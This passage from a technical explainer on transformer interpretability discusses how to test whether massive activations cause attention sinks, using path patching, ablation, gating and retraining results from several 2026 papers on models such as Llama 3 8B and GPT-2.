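Neither run requires inserting zero or an average. If a model builds the vector in stages, the patch should cover all the step-up MLPs together.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it. If zeroing block 0's MLP at the first token removes a sink in block 20, the head in block 20 may have lost its key's direction, the blocks in between may have passed on some other change, or the later tokens' queries may have changed. Path patching separates these routes by changing only what one later component receives.

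Suppose the test concerns the key of head $h$ in block $n$. The residual stream is a sum, so the experimenter can subtract the early output $m_0^{(\ell)}$ from the vector that this key uses and add a replacement $r$:

$$\tilde k_0^{(n,h)} = W_K^{(n,h)}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\left(x_0^{(n)}-m_0^{(\ell)}+r\right)$$

Every other calculation in the model, including the head's own queries and values, uses the ordinary vector $x_0^{(n)}$. If the head's attention to the first token disappears, the head's key depended directly on the early output. If the attention remains in this test but disappears in the full ablation, the early output must have acted through other layers or through the queries.

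Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the method for telling apart two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B also reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result.

Llama 3 8B offers a good case for this test. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues eliminated the BOS token's large norm by zeroing the MLP of block 0, while *House of Cards* places the neurons behind the massive activations in block 1. To find out whether block 0 works through block 1, subtract block 0's MLP output only from the input of block 1's MLP:

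$$\tilde m_0^{(1)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}\left(\mathrm{RMSNorm}\left(x_0^{(1)}+a_0^{(1)}-m_0^{(0)}\right)\right)$$

Everything else still receives block 0's output through the residual stream. If the first token's norm is now much closer to the other tokens' norms, block 0 contributes mainly by preparing the input for block 1. If the norm is as large as before, block 0 must contribute in some other way.

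Path patching can involve many paths. Llama 3 8B has 31 blocks after block 0, each with 32 heads, so block 0's MLP has 992 direct paths to keys alone. Several heads in this model also share one key, so changing the key for a single head requires a separate copy of it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with larger patches and using path patching only at the end, which keeps the number of paths manageable.

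The other drawback also occurs in ordinary ablation. When the largest term is removed, RMSNorm rescales what remains, so the key depends on a vector that the model would rarely, if ever, produce, even though the rest of the run is normal. Using a later token's MLP output for $r$ instead of zero may reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

### What a successful patch leaves open

Two papers warn against reading too much into patching. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports surprising differences between locating knowledge by causal methods and editing it, so finding the block behind the sinks may not show which weights to change to remove them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) warns that patching only some directions of a vector can create an illusion. Suppose channel A differs by 2 between two prompts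 but nothing later uses it, while channel B affects the output but is the same in both. A patch along the diagonal between them changes each channel by 1, so the output changes because of B, even though B did not differ between the prompts. Patching the whole vector would change only A, by 2, and would correctly have no effect on the output. A test that patches a single direction of an early MLP's output should therefore patch the whole output too.

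In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLPs at once had a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the peak of their summed separate effects, for windows of three, five and ten layers. A joint patch of several step-up MLPs may therefore show that the group is sufficient without showing what each one contributes. Zhang and Nanda also note that the MLP of block 0 strongly influences GPT-2's predictions whatever the task, so a change in predictions after patching that block is weak evidence about sinks in particular.

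### Choosing a method

Zeroing an early block's output at the first token is the simplest first test of whether attention sinks depend on that output, because it works even when every available text has a sink. Activation patching becomes more useful once two runs that differ in their sinks are available.

| Method | What it tests | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the early output at the first token | Whether the sinks need that output | Ordinary texts and access to the model's internal outputs | Zero may be an unnatural value, and the test can't show sufficiency |
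| Noising | Whether replacing the output with one from a run without the sink removes the sink | Two runs or positions, only one with a sink | It changes nothing if the two outputs are the same |
| Denoising | Whether the output is enough to create a sink | The same kind of pair | The restored output includes the effects of earlier components |
| Path patching | Whether the output directly affects one head's keys | A replacement value and code that changes a single component's input | There are many paths, and RMSNorm prevents their effects from adding up |
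| Removing the BOS token | Whether the sinks depend on that token | A model that normally uses a BOS token | It changes the whole run, so it can't isolate a block |
| Making a later token attend only to itself | Whether unmixed attention is enough to start a sink | Code that changes the attention mask | It acts before the step-up MLP and doesn't isolate it |
| Retraining with a different design | Whether sinks can form without large norms | A new training run | The new model may form its sinks differently |

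## Testing whether the large norm itself causes the attention sink

Zeroing the MLP output of block 0 at the BOS token removed both the large norm and the attention sinks in Llama 3 8B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues concluded that the massive activations drive the sinks, describing the result in a figure caption as "confirming causality". But they removed the whole vector, not just the massive activations, so the experiment can't show whether the later heads depend on the vector's length, its direction, or both.

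Sun and colleagues (2026) trained new models instead of ablating finished ones and concluded nearly the opposite, that attention sinks don't require massive activations.

### Possible causal diagrams

At least four arrangements of cause and effect fit the Llama 3 8B result.

| Account | Arrows | Prediction if the norm shrinks but the direction stays |
|---|---|---|
| The norm causes the sinks | MLP output → large norm → sinks | Sinks disappear |
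| Common cause | MLP output → large norm, and separately MLP output → key direction → sinks | Sinks remain |
| Size acts through direction | MLP output → a few dominant entries → key direction → sinks | Sinks remain while those entries dominate |
| Sinks cause the norm during training | Sinks → pressure on the weights → large norm | Sinks remain |

Zeroing the MLP output removes everything to the right of it in the first three rows, so those three accounts predict the same result. The last row describes how training shaped the weights and makes no prediction about an ablation in the trained model.

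In a pre-norm model, algebra nearly rules out the first account if "norm" means only the vector's overall length. Suppose an experimenter multiplies the first token's vector by a positive number $c$ after the early block, and multiplies everything that later sublayers add to it by $c$ too. The stream is then

$$c\,x_0 + c\,a_0 + c\,m_0 + \dots = c\,(x_0 + a_0 + m_0 + \dots)$$

and RMSNorm removes the $c$ before any sublayer can respond to it. Apart from the effect of RMSNorm's small constant, every attention weight stays the same whether $c$ is 1 or 1/1000. Overall length therefore has no effect by itself. For size to matter, it has to be size relative to something, either the other entries of the same vector or the vectors that later blocks add.

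Shi and colleagues hold a view close to the third account, in which the massive activation amplifies a direction the first token already has.

### Training models with smaller activations

To test whether sinks need massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. They changed one part of the design at a time and recorded the sink ratio (their term for the sink rate) and the largest activation.

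Three of their models use a different normalisation. Sandwich normalisation adds an extra RMSNorm to each sublayer's output, which stops any one sublayer from adding an enormous vector. A variant of it, with QK norm, normalises only the queries and keys on the input side. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a bounded, S-shaped function applied to each entry separately. The other three models replace the SwiGLU MLP with an older two-layer design (GeLU), a single linear layer or additional attention layers.

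| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm, SwiGLU) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation with QK norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GeLU MLP | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The normalisation changes cut the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 41, but the sinks remained and the models predicted text as well as the baseline. Replacing the MLP removed neither the sinks nor the large activations. The model with no MLPs still had sinks in 73.9% of its heads, so not every transformer needs the early MLP that Llama 3 8B depends on. The MLP experiments are weaker evidence about the norm, because all of those models still had activations above 600.

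The peak values leave a loophole. What matters to a later head is how far the largest entry dominates the vector, and this depends on the size of the other entries as well. For a vector of 4,096 channels with one peak $p$ and ordinary entries of size $s$, the peak's share of the squared length is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+4095\,s^2}$$

With $p=92$ and $s=0.4$, the share is 93%, so the vector would still point mostly along one channel. With $s=2$, it is only 34%. A peak of 92 alone therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the same mechanism as the baseline on a smaller scale.

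DynamicTanh provides better evidence because it mostly avoids this problem. It treats each entry separately, so one giant entry can't shrink the others as it does under RMSNorm. It also limits the giant entry itself, so the first token can't get the sparse, nearly constant vector that ordinary models rely on. Sun and colleagues found that a model with DynamicTanh still used the first token as a stable reference point, and they attributed this to mechanisms that don't depend on magnitude.

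I wouldn't read much into the exact sink ratios, though. Changing only the learning rate moved the ratio between 18.6% and 51.5%, and training the baseline on twice as much text raised it to 63.3%, so DynamicTanh's 61.0% is within the range that ordinary training choices produce. It is safer to conclude only that sinks remained common with DynamicTanh.

Larger activations also didn't come with more sinks under the same training choices. Switching off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. Doubling the training text halved the largest activation to 1,848 while the sink ratio rose. This is evidence against sinks strengthening steadily as activations grow, but it doesn't exclude a threshold above which further growth matters little. With ordinary entries of size 1, a peak of 1,848 already accounts for 99.9%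 of the vector's squared length, so making it larger could hardly change the vector's direction.

### Whether sinks cause the large norm

If later sublayers never receive the vector's length, it is odd that training makes the vector so long. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) propose in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the length matters in the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights. On their account, the sinks cause the large norm.

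A gradient measures how the model's error would change if a given vector changed slightly. Write $\nabla_z$ for the gradient with respect to a vector $z$. A head's output for token $t$ is an average of value vectors, so the gradient for the first token's value collects contributions from every token that attends to it:

$$\nabla_{v_0} = \sum_t \alpha_{t0}\,\nabla_{o_t}$$

In a 64-token text where every later token puts 90% of its attention on the first, the attention weights on the first token add up to $1+63\times0.9=57.7$. If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, they would add up to about 4.7. If the later tokens' gradients point in similar directions, the sink makes the first token's gradient about 12 times as large as it would be with even attention. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink.

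The gradient then has to pass back through RMSNorm to reach earlier layers. With $y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$ and $g_i$ as the learned gains, they show that

$$\lVert\nabla_x\rVert \le \frac{\max_i|g_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y\rVert$$

A longer $x$ passes back a weaker gradient because a change of a given size rotates a long vector less. Making the first token's vector 100 times longer lowers the limit on the gradient's size by a factor of 100. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret massive activations as a learned way of keeping the gradient under control.

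The first step of this account is well supported. In models trained for the study and in pretrained ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the first token's gradient at the attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

To test the rest, they trained models with a change called V-scale, which shrinks each value vector according to its own length:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

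The constant $C$ starts near the typical squared length of a value vector. Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is 1% of $C$, the gradient that passes back is 1–3% of its usual size. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is ten times $C$, the gradient is at least 91% of its usual size.

In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale reduced the median size of the gradient sink from 40.3 times the early-token average to 5.6 times. The attention sinks stayed strong, but the first token's norm clearly fell. A one-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern in its sinks and norms.

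V-scale changes the values in the forward pass as well as the gradients, so Chen and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter control that changes only the gradients. Like the V-scale models, it kept substantial sinks while its massive activations shrank.

This control is the most useful retraining experiment for this question because its forward pass has the same design as the baseline's, so the two models differ only in their trained weights. A standard pre-norm model can therefore have sinks with a much smaller norm, without a new kind of normalisation.

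Chen and colleagues show the norms and sink rates only as plots, and they ran the control at only one model size. The norm fell, but it may not have reached an ordinary level. A few entries could also still dominate the first token's vector, so the experiment separates sinks from extremely large norms better than from moderately large ones.

### Changes that remove both effects

Gated attention seems to point the other way, because it suppresses sinks and massive activations together. It multiplies a head's output by a gate that the model computes from the current token:

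$$\tilde o_t = \sigma(W_g h_t)\odot o_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the token's input vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. When a head's output wouldn't be useful, the gate can scale it to near zero, so the head no longer has to attend to a token that has little effect on the output.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* compares two models with the Pythia 410M design, one trained with these gates and one without. The third row is the first token's value gradient relative to the average for the other tokens.

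| Measurement | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| Massive activation | 320.0 | 67.4 |
| Relative value gradient | 25.40 | 5.67 |

The first row is an average over attention weights, so it can't be compared with a sink rate. If attention were spread evenly in a 512-token text, the first token would receive about 0.013 on average. If the texts were about that long, the gated model had practically no sink left.

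Larger models show the same effect. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) cite earlier work on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which gates cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. In their own models of about a million parameters, gates halved the largest activation (74.9 to 36.2) but had no clear effect on the sink. Average attention fell from 0.316 to 0.261, but it ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across three training runs of the ungated model. The gates also stayed mostly open, so these experiments are weak evidence either way.

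The design of the gate matters. When Sun and colleagues added gates to their 7B model, the results were as follows.

| Gate | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per channel, computed from the current vector | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% | 186 |
| One per token, shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per channel, the same for every input | 42.2% | 1,922 |

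Sinks nearly disappeared only when each head or channel had a gate that could respond to the current vector. The shared gate cut the largest activation by a factor of 12 but left about two thirds of the sinks. So even within gated attention, a large drop in the largest activation doesn't always come with a similar drop in sinks.

Other changes to attention also reduce both the sink and the massive activations. Softpick replaces the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to one, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that it produces a sink rate of 0% and no massive activations. In the 7B model of Sun and colleagues, reducing each head's query and key vectors from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4.1% and the largest activation to 291.

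These results are the best evidence that the large norm and the attention sink are closely linked in ordinary training. But all these changes act on attention, and the norm falls as a result. Shrinking the norm through normalisation didn't remove the sinks, as it should have if the norm produced them in every design. The results fit better with the idea that models develop a large norm to support sinks, either by giving the first token a distinctive direction or by controlling the gradients that sinks create.

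A very large activation is not sufficient for widespread sinks. Sun and colleagues normally trained their 7B model to predict tokens at positions 1 to 4,096. In one experiment, they computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, and the sink ratio fell to 13.0% even though the largest activation rose to 38,470, ten times the baseline. When they computed it only at positions 2,048 to 4,096, the sink ratio was 1.2% and the largest activation was 7,193.

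The result also fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' account, since fewer sinks should mean less concentrated gradients and a smaller norm. However, the remaining sink heads might still collect strong gradients from thousands of later tokens. Measuring the gradients in these models would test this.

The sink may move between models with different kinds of attention, which makes them harder to compare. Some models have a learned sink parameter, a built-in place for unused attention. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 has one, but it doesn't absorb all the unused attention, and the first token can still receive a substantial amount. A fair comparison should count attention to the built-in sink, the first token, and other tokens with little meaning.

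### Removing the sink token's value

According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the ordinary ones.

In the paper's intervention, removing the sink token's value vector can, surprisingly, bring the attention sinks back even with massive activations entirely suppressed. The value vector can affect attention only in later blocks, through what it adds to other tokens.

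Suppressing the massive activations plausibly weakens the sinks by leaving the first token with an ordinary value vector. Tokens that attend to it then take in a large amount of irrelevant information, which changes their queries in later blocks. Setting $v_0=0$ prevents this while leaving the current block's queries and keys intact. If so, the large norm would preserve the sinks by preventing a side effect of attending to the first token, not by attracting the attention.

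This would also give a possible new explanation for the Llama 3 8B ablation, that changed queries removed some of the sinks in the deeper blocks. Repeating the ablation with $v_0$ set to zero in every later block would test this. If some sinks return, the missing MLP output had removed them indirectly.

The ICML paper also suggests why gating, normalisation and KV biases (learned keys and values that don't belong to any token) can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The shared gate in the 7B model had this effect, but the gates for individual heads or channels removed both the massive activations and the sinks.

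### Different circuits in different models

GPT-2 shows how specific a sink's mechanism can be to one design. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it depends partly on a query bias, a fixed vector $b_Q$ that each head adds to every query. For a token whose vector is $x_j$, the bias contributes

$$\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

to the score. This doesn't depend on which token is attending, so a large $\Delta_0$ makes every later token favour the first one. It is large in GPT-2 because the MLP of block 0 gives the first token massive activations in the channels where the product of $b_Q$ and the key weights is largest.

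They changed parts of this path separately and measured average attention to the first token in blocks 3 to 10.

| Intervention | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for three massive channels | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of two tokens | 0.035 |
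| Swap their unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |

The first token attends only to itself, so changing the query bias or the key weights cannot alter its vector at any depth, and its norm does not change. Yet the sink lost about 55% of its strength in one case and 35% in the other. A large norm is therefore not enough for a full-strength sink in GPT-2, because the later heads also need the right query bias and key weights.

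These two tests don't show whether the large norm is necessary for the attention sink. Swapping the MLP-processed signals doesn't either, because it changes the signal's norm and direction at the same time.

Every part of this path matters in GPT-2, but Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other transformers form sinks without it. Many models have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in models with no MLPs and in models with no position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs form sinks through different circuits.

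This argument combines ablations in GPT-2 with observations of other models. It doesn't include results from retraining GPT-2 without each part, and the other models differ from GPT-2 in many ways. This is less of a problem for MLPs, because Sun and colleagues' attention-only model comes from a controlled comparison and also has sinks.

### Why ablation and retraining can disagree

Ablation removes part of a trained model while keeping the weights fixed, so it tests what that model relies on. Retraining without the part lets all the weights adapt, so it tests what a model can learn without that part. A sink can depend completely on a large norm in one model and form without one in another.

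The earlier four-channel example can show both. In it, the MLP adds $(99,0,0,0)$ to the first of 20 tokens, and a head scores each normalised vector with the weights $(3,-1,-1,-1)$. Suppose a new normalisation limits the addition to $(0.99,0,0,0)$, so the first token's norm is nearly ordinary.

| Addition to the first token | Head's weights | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 0.95 |
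| 0.99 | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | (9, −3, −3, −3) | 0.98 |

With the original weights, shrinking the addition weakens the sink considerably. If training can also triple the head's weights, the small addition produces an even stronger sink than before. Ablating the finished model therefore shows that its sink depends on the large addition, while retraining shows that a model can learn to form a sink without it.

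A model trained without the large norm might learn another way to produce an attention sink. But a model that relies on the norm and has learned no alternative would still lose its sink if the norm were removed after training.

The effect of removing sinks also depends on whether the model has already learned to use them. In models that had, Shi and colleagues found that completely eliminating sinks consistently made performance worse, while weakening them moderately improved it. The 7B model that Sun and colleagues trained with a gate for each channel had few sinks from the start, and its perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the baseline.

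The retraining results therefore contradict the broad claim that attention sinks require massive activations, but they are consistent with the finding that Llama 3 8B needs the MLP output of block 0. Testing whether Llama 3 8B itself needs the large norm, rather than the direction that comes with it, requires intervening on the trained model to change one without changing the other.

### Shrinking the vector without turning it

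A direct test is to rescale the first token's vector once, just after the block that enlarges it:

$$x_0^{(n)} \;\rightarrow\; c\,x_0^{(n)}, \qquad c = \frac{\text{average norm of the other tokens}}{\lVert x_0^{(n)}\rVert}$$

This proposed test needs only one changed line in the hook, which gives the first token an ordinary norm without changing its direction. Because of RMSNorm, the attention weights in block $n$ must stay the same, so comparing them checks the code. Any effect on the sinks must appear from block $n+1$ onwards.

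Rescaling the first token's vector can have an effect because the later additions keep their normal size. At the end of block $n$, the vector is $c\,x_0+a_0+m_0$ instead of $x_0+a_0+m_0$. A perpendicular addition of norm 5 barely turns a vector of norm 1,000, but the same addition turns it by about 27 degrees if the vector is first rescaled to a norm of 10.

If the sinks persist through the middle of the model, that model doesn't need the large norm to maintain them. If they fade over several blocks, the large norm matters because it keeps what later blocks add from changing the direction of the first token's vector. To confirm this, the experimenter can repeat the run and also multiply those later additions by $c$. The sinks should then return in full, even though the vector is still short.

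If a model enlarges the vector in stages, the rescaling has to come after the last stage, or the next MLP will make the vector long again. The measurement should stop before the late blocks that normally cancel the massive activations. Those blocks may still subtract a huge vector from the rescaled token, which would leave it with a large vector pointing in the opposite direction.
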